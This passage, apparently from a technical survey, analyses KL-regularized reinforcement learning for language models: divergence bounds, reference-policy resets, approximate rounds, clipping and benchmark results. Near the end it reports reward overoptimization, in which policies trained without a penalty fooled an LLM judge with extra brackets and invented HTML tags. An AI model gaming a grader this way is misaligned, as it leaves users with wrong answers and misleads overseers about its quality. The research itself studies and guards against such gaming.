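Neither distance limits the ratio of two probabilities, but the maximal log-ratio does. It is the largest value of |log(P(y)/Q(y))| over all responses y. If each step changes every response's probability by at most a factor of e^ε, then N steps change it by at most a factor of e^(Nε). KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so the total drift in KL is also at most Nε.

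The following table compares these measures on the rare response whose probability rose from 0.001·e^−100 to 0.001 and then to 0.03. It also includes the Rényi divergence of order 2, defined below.

| Measure | First step | Second step | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.099 | 0.073 | 0.17 | 3.07 |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.022 | 0.101 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
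| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 93.1 | 0.6 | 93.7 | 99.9 |
| Maximal log-ratio | 100 | 3.4 | 103.4 | 103.4 |

This change is small in total variation. The average of any score between 0 and 1 moves by at most 0.03, so a policy can drift by 3.07 nats and still behave the same way on most occasions. Total variation is the wrong measure if the response is harmful enough that a single occurrence matters, because the base policy would almost never produce it and the final policy does so 3% of the time.

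A fixed penalty coefficient does limit the maximal log-ratio if the rewards are bounded. An exact round is an exponential tilt, so no log-ratio can exceed Δr/β, where Δr is again the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 5, ten rounds change no response's probability by more than a factor of e², or 7.4. The variance of such a reward is at most Δr²/4, which also gives a bound on the drift:

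KL(π_N‖π_0) ≤ (N·Δr/β)²/8

For these ten rounds, that is 0.5 nats. A hard KL budget offers no such guarantee because its coefficient β_t can become very small, as in the e^−200 example.

For language models, a limit on log-ratios has to apply to complete responses. If each token's probability can rise by up to 20% in one step, the probability of a 400-token response can rise by a factor of 1.2^400, a log-ratio of 73. The limit is also impractical to check, because the largest ratio may belong to a response that nobody samples.

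Losses of entropy, a measure of a policy's randomness, also add up across steps. If each step can reduce the entropy for a prompt by at most a fixed amount, N steps can reduce it by at most N times that amount. *Model-Free Trajectory-based Policy Optimization with Monotonic Improvement* (Akrour, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2016) combines such a limit with a KL budget on successive policies. In its simulated task of swinging up a two-link pole, a tighter entropy limit slowed learning at first but led to better policies. However, entropy limits don't bound drift, because a policy can change without losing entropy, as the normal distribution did when its mean moved 14 standard deviations.

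### Rényi divergences and the missing tail

The problem of chained divergences also arises in differential privacy, a field that limits how much the output of a data analysis can depend on one person's record. To protect a group of k people, researchers need to know what happens when k records change. Changing them one at a time gives a chain of k steps between output distributions, just like a sequence of policies. (Privacy budgets are known for adding up, but that rule covers the combined results of several analyses, not this chain.)

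The field often uses Rényi divergences, which depend on an order α > 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = log( Σ_y P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to responses that are much more likely under P than under Q, and as α goes to infinity the divergence depends only on the largest value of log(P/Q). After the first step in the table, the order-2 divergence is 93 nats, but the KL divergence is only 0.099.

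Rényi divergences don't obey the ordinary triangle inequality either, but Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, gives a weak version. One case is

D_α(π_2‖π_0) ≤ ((α − 1/2)/(α − 1)) · D_{2α}(π_2‖π_1) + D_{2α−1}(π_1‖π_0)

Bounding the total Rényi divergence at order 2 thus requires bounds on the steps at orders 4 and 3. As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence and the factor in front goes to infinity, so the inequality cannot bound the total KL divergence from KL budgets alone. Applying the inequality repeatedly extends it to longer chains. If each of eight steps has an order-16 divergence of at most ε, Mironov's result limits the order-2 divergence of the total to 27ε. KL divergence is never larger than order-2 divergence, so the total KL drift is also at most 27ε.

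Bun and Steinke (2016) show in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that if the Rényi divergence of each step satisfies D_α ≤ ρα for all α > 1, then N steps satisfy D_α ≤ N²ρα. A normal distribution with a moving mean reaches this bound exactly. The N² law therefore bounds the total drift when each step has tails no heavier than in that example. The bound does not apply to the widening normal distribution because its Rényi divergences are infinite at high enough orders.

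In a single step, limiting a higher-order Rényi divergence also keeps rare events rare much more effectively than limiting KL. In Mironov's example, the order-10 divergence is at most 0.1, so an event with a probability of one in a million can become at most 4.4 times as likely. A KL budget of 0.1 nats allows the same event's probability to rise to 1.2%.

Estimating such tails from samples is hard, even for ordinary KL divergence. A sample of 200 responses from π_1 has an 82% chance of missing the rare response, in which case the estimated KL divergence from π_0 would be close to zero. A sample of 200 responses from π_2 has a 99.8% chance of including it at least once, and a single occurrence adds about 0.5 nats to the estimated total drift. Developers can compute this estimate by keeping a copy of π_0 and averaging log(π_t/π_0) over fresh responses from π_t. They would not detect the same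 change by recording only the divergences between consecutive policies.

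## What changes when each step is solved only approximately

In practice, each round only approximates the exponential tilt, because training uses a limited sample of scored responses and a finite number of gradient steps on a neural network. The next round then uses the resulting policy, including its errors, as its reference.

Let q_{t+1} be the exact tilt of π_t, and let e_t(y) = log(π_{t+1}(y)/q_{t+1}(y)) be the error that the round leaves in the log-probability of response y. The induction for exact rounds still works and gives

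π_N(y) = π_0(y) · exp( N·r(y)/β + e_0(y) + … + e_{N−1}(y) ) / Z_N

An inexact round with reward r is therefore the same as an exact round with reward r + β·e_t. These errors behave like the reward errors discussed earlier. Independent errors partly average out, while consistent ones grow as fast as the reward signal. With a fixed reference, a later round can correct an earlier round's error because both have the same target. After a reset, the error is part of the new reference, so moving back incurs a penalty.

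### How accurate each round has to be

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues says how much error the 1/N rate can tolerate. Let C be the average over prompts of 1/p_0, which is the expected number of samples from the base policy needed to see an optimal response. Suppose every round satisfies

KL(π_{t+1}‖q_{t+1}) ≤ 1 / ( 64 · C · N² · log(eN) )

Then the final policy falls short of the maximum reward by at most β·log(2C)/N. The bound for exact rounds is β·log(C)/N, so the errors add only a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. On most prompts, every policy in the sequence also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base policy did.

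The tolerance is very strict, about 10^−8 nats for C = 1,000 and N = 20. Suppose the optimal response to a single prompt has probability p = 0.001. Deleting that response and rescaling the rest introduces an error of only log(1/(1 − p)), or about 0.001 nats, but no later round can restore the response. The tolerance therefore has to be well below 1/C.

A gradual loss is even harder to notice. If an error reduces the probability p by a small fraction a, the KL divergence is only about p·a²/2. In the example, twenty errors with a = 0.034 halve the probability, and each has a KL divergence of about 6·10^−7 nats. The theorem's tolerance is about 60 times smaller than that. In general, if N equal errors together halve the probability, each has a KL divergence of about 0.24·p/N², which explains the factor C·N² in the theorem.

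The theorem doesn't depend on β, the type of policy or the training method. It assumes only that all policies give every response some positive probability and that every round meets the tolerance. No developer could check the tolerance directly, since a sample of responses can't reveal a divergence as small as 10^−8 nats. The guarantee for "most" prompts is also weak, since at N = 20 it means at least 75% of them.

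### Measuring errors from a good policy's point of view

Shu and colleagues account for the same errors differently in their Proposition 13. They choose a comparison policy π†, such as the base policy conditioned on optimal responses, and define the drift of a round as

KL(π†‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π†‖q_{t+1})

This is how much farther π† is from the actual policy than from the exact one. (It has nothing to do with the total drift from π_0.) On average over π_0 to π_{N−1}, the reward then falls short of J(π†) by at most

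β · KL(π†‖π_0)/N + Δr²/(8β) + β · (average drift per round)

The first term is the usual 1/N rate. The second doesn't shrink with N, and it is absent from the bound for exact rounds with a fixed reward. Making it vanish requires β to grow in proportion to √N, and the bound then falls only as 1/√N. The bound also applies to the average policy, not the last one, which may be worse when the rounds are inexact.

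Its advantage is that errors add up without a factor of C·N². The rarity of good responses still affects the bound, but now through the drift. In the example above, each of the 20 errors has a drift of 0.035 nats, because π† always gives the response whose probability is shrinking. With β = 0.5, they raise the bound by 0.017. If a step gave that response zero probability, the drift would be infinite.

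Shu and colleagues trace the drift to four sources: too few samples, a poor estimate of the constant that makes probabilities sum to one, incomplete optimization, and policies the model can't represent. Training longer on the same batch reduces only the error from incomplete optimization.

### Why not use one round with a small coefficient

A single round with coefficient β/N has the same exact solution as N rounds with coefficient β, and it avoids accumulating errors over rounds. But gradient steps may take extremely long to find that solution.

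Consider plain policy gradient, which increases the expected reward by gradient ascent. Give each response its own adjustable score θ_y, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ_y). The gradient of J with respect to θ_y is

π(y) · (r(y) − J(π))

An exact round changes the log-odds between two responses by their reward difference divided by β, however rare they are. A gradient step also scales each response's change by its probability, so common responses move faster than rare ones.

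Huang and colleagues construct a problem where this favors a suboptimal response even with exact gradients. The optimal response has reward 1, the second-best has reward 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε other responses have reward 0. The base policy gives the optimal response probability 1/6 and the second-best 1/3, and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With ε = 0.01, the average reward starts at 0.49, and the first gradient is 0.085 for the optimal response and 0.16 for the second-best. The second-best response gains probability faster because it starts out more likely, and its lead makes it grow faster still, while the average reward rises at every step.

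By the time the bad responses are nearly gone, the optimal one has almost disappeared too. Its score then rises very slowly, because the gradient for that score is proportional to the response's probability, which is now tiny. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They prove in Theorem 2.1 that reaching a shortfall of ε, and staying there, takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε. Sampling from the untrained base policy would find the optimal response in six tries on average. With ε = 0.0001, however, the probability of that response falls below one in ten billion during training, and the run takes at least 57 billion steps.

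A KL penalty toward π_0 doesn't prevent the collapse. Its coefficient β can be at most about 2.2ε, or 0.00022 here, to keep the final shortfall within ε. The penalty then raises the incentive to restore a response by only 0.00022 for each nat of log-probability it has lost. Without the penalty, the lower bound is even worse.

The theorem describes a worst case, and the reward at stake is small: a policy stuck on the second response at ε = 0.0001 earns 0.9997 instead of 1. For a plot, Huang and colleagues made the problem less extreme, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and an initial probability of 1/16 for the optimal response. They then counted gradient steps until the average reward reached 0.99:

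| Reference | β | Gradient steps per round | Steps to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | – | 7,364 |
| Reset | 1.28 | 100 | 2,911 |
| Reset | 1.28 | 10 | 520 |

Exact rounds with β = 1.28 would pass 0.99 in round 30, as does the run with 100 steps per round. The effective coefficient is then 1.28/30, or 0.043, almost the same as the fixed coefficient in the first row. So the run with a fixed reference and the run with 100 steps per round have nearly the same target policy, but the resets make that policy easier to reach by gradient ascent.

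### Why a round with a large coefficient is easier

Huang and colleagues show that, at any point in a round, the remaining gap in the objective is at most M/2 times the slope toward the solution. The slope is the gradient multiplied by the remaining change in the parameters, and M is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the target's probability to the current policy's. When M is moderate, a small slope means that the round is almost finished. During coverage collapse M becomes huge, so a small slope is weak evidence that the solution is near.

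A large β keeps M small because it keeps the target close to the starting point. In the analysis, setting β to an upper bound on the size of the reward keeps M below e^4, about 55, in every round.

Small steps also make better use of samples. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of the base policy's answers, and training reweights sampled answers to match the tilt. A single round that reaches 99% has to put nearly all the weight on the few correct samples, so 10,000 samples are worth about 100 unweighted ones, by a formula in Shu and colleagues. Ten rounds with β = 1 also reach 99%, and if each uses 1,000 fresh samples, each round's samples are worth at least about 780 unweighted ones.

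Huang and colleagues need a softmax linear policy for a complete guarantee. Such a policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(φ(x,y)·θ), where φ is a fixed list of numerical features and training adjusts only the weights θ. This resembles fine-tuning the last layer of a language model and freezing the rest. They also assume the reward is linear in the same features, r = φ·θ*. Each exact round then adds θ*/β to the weights, so exact training moves them in a straight line.

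For this class, they prove that a version of PPO with resets and a KL penalty, but no clipping, reaches a shortfall of ε in a number of gradient steps proportional to C/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors and the scale of the reward. The number of samples scales the same way with C and ε. Halving ε therefore requires about eight times as many steps and samples, because it doubles the number of rounds and makes the tolerance four times stricter.

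The guarantee covers single-turn tasks, in which the model gives one complete response and receives one reward. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work. They expect the main ideas to apply more widely but say that richer models may bring difficulties their framework misses. They treat a response as one unit, but real responses are sequences of tokens that vary in length, and the probability ratios of these sequences can be very large. They measure the base policy only by how often it already gives optimal responses, so the theory doesn't explain how training could produce new abilities.

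### Responses that training never samples

Training on samples gets no signal from a response that never appears in a batch. Shu and colleagues calculate that if the new policy can produce only the sampled responses, even the best such policy falls short of the round's optimum by β·log(1/q), where q is the probability that the exact tilt gives to those responses. More passes over the same batch can't reduce this shortfall.

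Drawing new samples each round may not reveal the unseen response, because it becomes rarer as training favors the others. Suppose its probability starts at 0.1% and falls by a tenth after each round in which it doesn't appear. If each round draws 20 responses, the chance that it ever appears, even over infinitely many rounds, is at most 20 · 0.001 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 0.2. There is therefore at least an 80% chance that it never appears.

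When each step is solved only approximately from limited samples, the sampling affects which policy training converges to, as well as how fast it converges. The policy converges to the best response that training has found, which may not be the best response overall, even though every response had a positive probability at the start.

Hsu and colleagues tested PPO on a problem where one action earned about 1, half of the actions earned 0 and the others earned about 0.5. With up to 100 actions, PPO with a KL penalty toward the previous policy always found the best action. With 1,000 actions, it found the best action in only about 30% of runs, because that action rarely appeared in a batch. PPO with clipping found it in about half of the runs with 100 actions and in fewer than 10% with 1,000.

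### The mean-reward baseline in Kimi-style losses

Some methods carry out a round by regression. Taking logarithms of the exact tilt gives

log( π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) ) = r(y)/β − log c_t

so a model can learn the step by fitting its log-ratios to the right-hand side. The constant c_t is an average of exp(r/β) under π_t, which is hard to estimate when β is small. The developers of the Kimi language models replaced log c_t with J(π_t)/β, the mean reward over β.

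This replacement is always too small unless all rewards are equal, so the probabilities would add up to more than one if the model matched every target. The fit has to compromise. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, solved for the result exactly. The new policy maximizes

J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_t) − (λ/(2β)) · χ²(π‖π_t)

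where χ² is the average under π_t of (π(y)/π_t(y) − 1)², and the weight λ follows from the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The baseline thus adds a second pull toward the current policy.

In the opening two-answer example, the first round with the mean baseline raises the share of right answers to 38.3%, compared with 40.5% for an exact round. The difference is much larger when β is small and right answers are rare. Starting from 10% right answers with β = 0.05, an exact round leaves about two wrong answers in 100 million, while a round with the mean baseline leaves 10% wrong.

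The extra penalty changes how fast the policies converge, but not their limit. It is zero at π = π_t, so keeping the current policy still incurs no penalty, and an exact solution of the penalized step can't lower the reward. The probabilities of responses with equal rewards still change by equal factors, so tied optimal responses keep their base proportions. But N rounds are no longer equivalent to one round with coefficient β/N, and with more than two reward levels the policies no longer follow the path they would take without the extra penalty.

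Huang and colleagues need a larger β to keep the bias small enough for their guarantee, and this raises the number of gradient steps from order 1/ε^3 to order 1/ε^3.5. They also show that comparing two responses to the same prompt, as DPO does, removes the bias.

The slower step can still be the better choice with few samples. Suppose 1% of answers are right, β = 0.05, and training estimates the baseline for each answer from 15 others. Usually all 15 are wrong, and the regression target for a wrong answer is no change in log-probability. If one of the 15 is right, the target becomes a drop of 17.3 nats when the baseline is an estimate of log c_t, but only 1.3 nats when it is the mean. Xu and colleagues found that training with the estimated constant was unstable for this reason and could collapse, and that the mean baseline kept it stable.

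### Clipping

When a method uses both a KL penalty and clipping, the effect of clipping depends on how wide the clipping interval is. Huang and colleagues choose the narrowest interval guaranteed to contain every ratio between the exact tilt and the reference, which is e^(−2/β) to e^(2/β) for rewards between −1 and 1. The tilt then remains the optimum, and exact rounds converge to the same limit at the same speed as they would without clipping. Clipping helps when the reward is estimated from samples, because it prevents any sample from contributing a very large ratio to the estimate.

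By this rule, PPO's usual 20% upper limit would suit a β of about 11. If β is much smaller, the probabilities of many good responses grow by the same maximum factor, so the round barely separates the best response from the second best. With exact rounds and nonnegative rewards, this only slows training, because leaving the policy unchanged still incurs no penalty.

Clipping without a KL penalty has no such guarantee, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether it can prevent coverage collapse. It also doesn't pull the policy back after too large a step. Hsu and colleagues trained a Gaussian policy on a reward with a narrow peak surrounded by noise. The clipped version found the peak, but after about ten iterations a large gradient step moved the policy off it. The clipped objective has no gradient for samples already beyond the limit in the favorable direction, so it couldn't correct the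 step. The policy then drifted away because its new samples contained little useful reward. A KL penalty would have produced a strong gradient back toward the previous policy.

### Rewards that the policy class cannot represent

Huang and colleagues prove that a softmax linear policy can represent the exact tilt only if the reward is linear in the policy's features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Otherwise, each round can produce only the best approximation that such a policy can represent.

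Limits on what a model can represent can change the policy that repeated steps converge to. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, which makes long answers more or less likely on all prompts alike. On half of the prompts, a long answer gets a reward of 1 and a short one gets 0. On the other half, a short answer gets 0.6 and a long one gets 0. Long answers get 0.2 more on average, so each round adds 0.2/β to their log-odds, and the policy converges to always writing long answers. Its average reward is then 0.5, although a policy that could tell the prompts apart would get 0.8. More samples, gradient steps or rounds would not close this gap.

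The policy may not even reach the best result within its class. If the policy can be any distribution, a small move toward better responses has a gain proportional to its size and a penalty proportional to the square of its size, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the move is small enough. In a restricted class, the nearest better policy may be so far away that the penalty exceeds the gain, and the policy then doesn't change in that round. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) also points out that the standard updates may need modification to stay within such a class, and that the modification depends on the restriction.

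### Stopping a round early

Taking fewer gradient steps per round leaves each round short of its target, but it can reduce the total number of gradient steps. In the table above, the run with 10 steps per round needed 52 rounds instead of 30, yet it used less than a fifth of the gradient steps. It was the fastest of the five settings that Huang and colleagues tried, which ranged from 1 to 100 steps per round.

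If each round takes only one gradient step before the reference resets, the KL penalty has no effect, because its gradient is zero at the start of a round. The run is then plain policy gradient, and coverage collapse can return. In the three-reward problem with exact gradients, stopping each round early still affects only the speed of convergence, but the delay can be exponential. With sampled responses, the optimal response may become too rare to be sampled again, which also changes the limit.

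TRPO avoids this problem because it rescales the gradient by the Fisher information. For a policy with a separate score for each response, this rescaling cancels the factor π(y), so even a single step is an exponential tilt.

Huang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly takes one to four gradient steps per inner loop and often leaves out the KL penalty or keeps its reference fixed. Their theory suggests choosing β, the number of steps, the batch size and the clipping limits together.

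## What training runs with reference resets have shown

If each round were solved exactly, measured reward would rise after each reset, outputs would become less varied, and the KL divergence from π_0 would grow over the training run. Most published experiments compare only final scores, which can show that resets helped but not whether the policy changed as predicted during training.

### Which recipes reset the reference

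Many recent recipes build on GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues cite the DeepSeek models and ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, as examples of GRPO training with reference resets. In the Kimi models' regression loss, the reset is implicit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes replacing it late in training, when the training starts to require reasoning almost entirely in a chosen language.

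Other recipes have no KL penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives DAPO as an example and notes that such recipes use rule-based rewards.

| Recipe | Reference policy | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek-R1 | Reset during training | Huang and colleagues |
| ProRL | Reset when the reward stops improving | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Prolonged training | Reset periodically, along with the optimizer | *Scaling Up RL* |
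| Kimi models, on-policy REBEL | Latest policy, built into the loss | Huang and colleagues |
| Multi-turn DPO for mathematics | Reset after each of three rounds | Xiong and colleagues |
| Progressive code-switching | Reset late in training | *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* |
| TR-DPO | Reset during training | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Online iterative DPO for chat | Fixed at the supervised model | Xiong and colleagues |
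| DAPO | No KL penalty | Liu and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo | No KL penalty with rule-based rewards | Ackermann and colleagues |

### GRPO's penalty is not quite the one in the theory

Training recipes that reset the reference may still take different steps if they compute the KL penalty differently. The gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) weights each sampled response by log(π/π_ref). Liu and colleagues show that GRPO's usual loss uses the weight 1 − π_ref/π instead. The two weights are nearly equal when π is close to π_ref. But for a response that is 100 times as likely under π as under π_ref, the log weight is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99, so GRPO's loss restrains such responses much less.

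Averaged over the policy's own responses, GRPO's term is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse order. If we treat each response as a unit, an exact round then has the form derived earlier for budgets with the old policy first:

π_{t+1}(y) = β·π_t(y) / (μ − r(y))

where μ makes the probabilities sum to one. Repeated rounds still approach a greedy policy, but N rounds with coefficient β no longer equal one round with β/N. Suppose 20% of answers are right, with rewards of 1 and 0. One round at β = 0.05 leaves 4% wrong answers and a second leaves 0.2%, whereas a single round at β = 0.025 leaves 2%. With this loss, lowering β is a poor substitute for resetting the reference.

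According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL uses a different loss from standard GRPO, one whose gradient matches that of KL(π‖π_ref) when the current policy generates the responses. The exponential tilt therefore describes ProRL's rounds better than standard GRPO's.

### Mathematics and code

The prolonged-training recipe added resets because progress had slowed. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training continues, which shrinks the updates. A fixed reference should have this effect once the policy nears the exponential tilt of that reference, and a reset lets the policy move again. However, the recipe also restarts the optimizer at each reset, which could account for some of the renewed progress.

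Xiong and colleagues compared fixed and reset references more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds with their multi-turn version of DPO, and tested it on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH benchmark. The model sampled new solutions every round in both setups, so fresh data alone can't explain the difference between them. The table also lists the effective coefficient that three exact rounds would give.

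| Reference | β | Effective coefficient | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Reset | 0.5 | 0.167 | 82.8% | 49.7% |
| Reset | 0.1 | 0.033 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Reset | 0.01 | 0.003 | 81.7% | 50.1% |

At β = 0.1, resets add 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. A smaller effective coefficient does not explain these gains, because the reset run at β = 0.5 also scored higher than the fixed run on both benchmarks. Its effective coefficient is larger than the fixed run's, so exact training would have left it closer to the base policy.

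The DPO loss suggests another reason. It weights each pair of responses by σ(−m), where m is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. The weight is 0.5 right after a reset, when m is zero, and falls to 0.047 by the time m reaches 3. Resetting the reference at that point therefore makes the weight about ten times larger, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly. That would speed up training even if the final target stayed the same. A fixed-reference run with a smaller β or more training might have caught up, but the comparison includes only one fixed coefficient.

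The rounds were also far from exact. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an exact round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, so a prompt answered correctly 1% of the time would go above 99% in one round. The share of correct solutions among the training samples rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. The run with β = 0.01 improved most on GSM8K in the first round but gained less afterward, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in the samples. With exact rounds, its smaller β would have kept it ahead in every round.

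Solutions became less varied as the reference moved, which is the predicted sharpening. Drawing one third of the samples from the previous round's model, instead of drawing all of them from the latest model, raised the final scores from 83.1% and 49.5% to 83.9% and 51.2%. With samples from only the latest model, accuracy on MATH stopped improving in the third round. Training also made a correct solution more likely among a few attempts, but with more than 16 attempts per problem the trained and untrained models did about equally well. This is what we would expect if training mostly raises the probability of solutions that the base policy can already produce. The experiment did not track KL divergence from the base policy.

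Shu and colleagues tested fresh sampling with their weighted fine-tuning method. One version samples responses once from the base policy. The other repeatedly samples from the latest policy, which also resets the reference. These are the best checkpoints of each run:

| Task and model | Before training | Sampled once | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.3% | 54.4% | 55.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
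| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 92.0% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| HumanEval (code), Qwen3.5-9B | 89.4% | 92.4% | 94.1% |

Refreshing the reference helped in all four cases, by 1.0 to 1.7 points. But each number comes from a single run, and in three of the four cases the best refreshed checkpoint had also trained for more optimizer steps. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so one point is about 13 problems. At 92% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 0.8 points.

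The training curves fit the theory somewhat better than the final scores do. The version with a single sample often peaked and then leveled off or declined, while refreshing the samples and the reference raised the best score further. Shu and colleagues call this suggestive, because they did not match the budgets or measure how often the policy produced useful responses. Their method changes the samples and the reference together, so even a matched experiment would not separate the two effects.

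*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* reports that performance drops substantially when the KL penalty and the resets are removed together from the multilingual recipe. This supports a penalty with resets over no penalty, but it doesn't show whether a fixed reference would have worked as well. It may not have, because the recipe gradually increases the amount of reasoning required in the target language, so a penalty toward an early policy would increasingly oppose the rewarded behavior.

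### Learned reward models

With a learned reward model, researchers can separate the reward that training maximizes from the quality they want. They use a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges and train a smaller proxy on its labels. They then train the policy using only the proxy and score the result with the gold model.

Ackermann and colleagues used this design for summaries of Reddit posts. They compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets every 200 gradient steps at β = 0.3. If each round were solved exactly, the run with resets would have an effective coefficient of 0.06 after five rounds and 0.05 after six. At step 1,200, the end of the sixth round, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

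If every round were solved exactly, all runs would follow the same path, so a plot of gold score against KL from π_0 should give one curve. In the experiment, resets outperformed every fixed coefficient on such a plot. They also outperformed lowering the coefficient to β/t in round t with the reference fixed, although exact training would have the same target in each round under both schemes. The benefit therefore seems to come from the route that training takes. However, the experiment put the penalty in the loss, using a software library's standard estimate. If that estimate was GRPO's usual form, the two schemes did not have exactly the same targets.

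Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change its reward. They argue that a reward model's errors often create sharp peaks, with very different scores for similar responses. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward had leveled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's current outputs shrank with it. Longer rounds gave better results, so they continued each round after the reward had stopped rising. Short rounds worked better in Huang and colleagues' small three-reward problem, but there the reward was accurate and speed was the only concern.

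The next table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the ones in the dataset.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| TR-DPO, reset reference | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
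| GRPO, reset reference | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets improved GRPO by 8 to 16 points on three models and made almost no difference on the fourth. TR-DPO, a 2024 version of DPO that updates its reference, was slightly worse than DPO on the two Pythia models and slightly better on the two Qwen models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains less from resets because it has no reward model with sharp peaks to exploit. Another possible reason is that DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so training after a reset counts the same evidence again. Xiong and colleagues' version of DPO, which did benefit from resets, collected new solutions in each round.

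The results were less favorable on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers. Resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% on models of increasing size, while a fixed reference scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. For the middle size, the researchers repeated the whole pipeline with three different supervised and reward models. Resets lost by 2.8 and 0.5 points in two of the repetitions and won by 3.9 points in the third, which had the most accurate reward model. Three repetitions are weak evidence, but the pattern is what we would expect if resets increase both the benefit of a good reward and the damage from a bad one.

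The summarization runs lasted about 1,500 steps, or seven or eight rounds, which is too short to show whether gold scores eventually fall. In the earlier four-response example, true quality also rose for six rounds, then fell as the overrated text came to dominate.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied overoptimization when developers also retrain the reward model. Overoptimization means that the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled new responses before each of four rounds. They compared starting each round from the supervised model, from the latest policy, or from a mixture of the latest policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from.

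Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. Each round started with the KL from the supervised model that had built up in earlier rounds. The policy exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved in every round, with preference data selected the same way. Mixing the weights improved results steadily on average, but it could not fix runs that had already gone badly wrong.

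This fits the formula for changing rewards. A policy that continues through four exact rounds depends on the sum of all four reward models, including the first and least accurate, while one that restarts depends only on the latest. The formula doesn't explain the poor recovery, though, because exact rounds with a corrected reward would eventually undo the damage. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to lost entropy, meaning that after long training the policy's responses had become too uniform for it to improve.

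The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the reference itself. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so even a policy 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 in reward. The limit of 6,000 training steps per round probably restrained the policy more than the penalty did. Restarting changes both the starting weights and the reference, and with such a weak penalty, the starting weights probably matter more.

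### When the maximum of the reward is the right goal

If a program can verify that an answer is correct, a permanent penalty for moving away from π_0 keeps the model similar to an earlier, worse one and results in fewer correct answers. Resets then serve to reach the maximum in manageable steps. Xiong and colleagues make this case for mathematics, where they consider the reward more accurate than in general chat. They also expect correct reasoning to make up a small part of the possible responses, so they see less value in variety.

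With a proxy reward, the permanent penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the proxy's errors, and each reset weakens that limit. Ackermann and colleagues showed how much the limit can matter by training Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. The first gave up to 2 points for the final answer, checked by a program, and up to 3 points for correct format. The second replaced the program's check with a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

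| Reward and model size | Before training | No KL penalty | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Answer check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge model, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge model, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the answer check supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference. When the judge supplied it, the larger model's accuracy rose to 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The experiment used no resets and did not tune the penalty coefficient of 0.05, but it is still relevant because training without a penalty optimizes for the same unregularized maximum that repeated resets approach.

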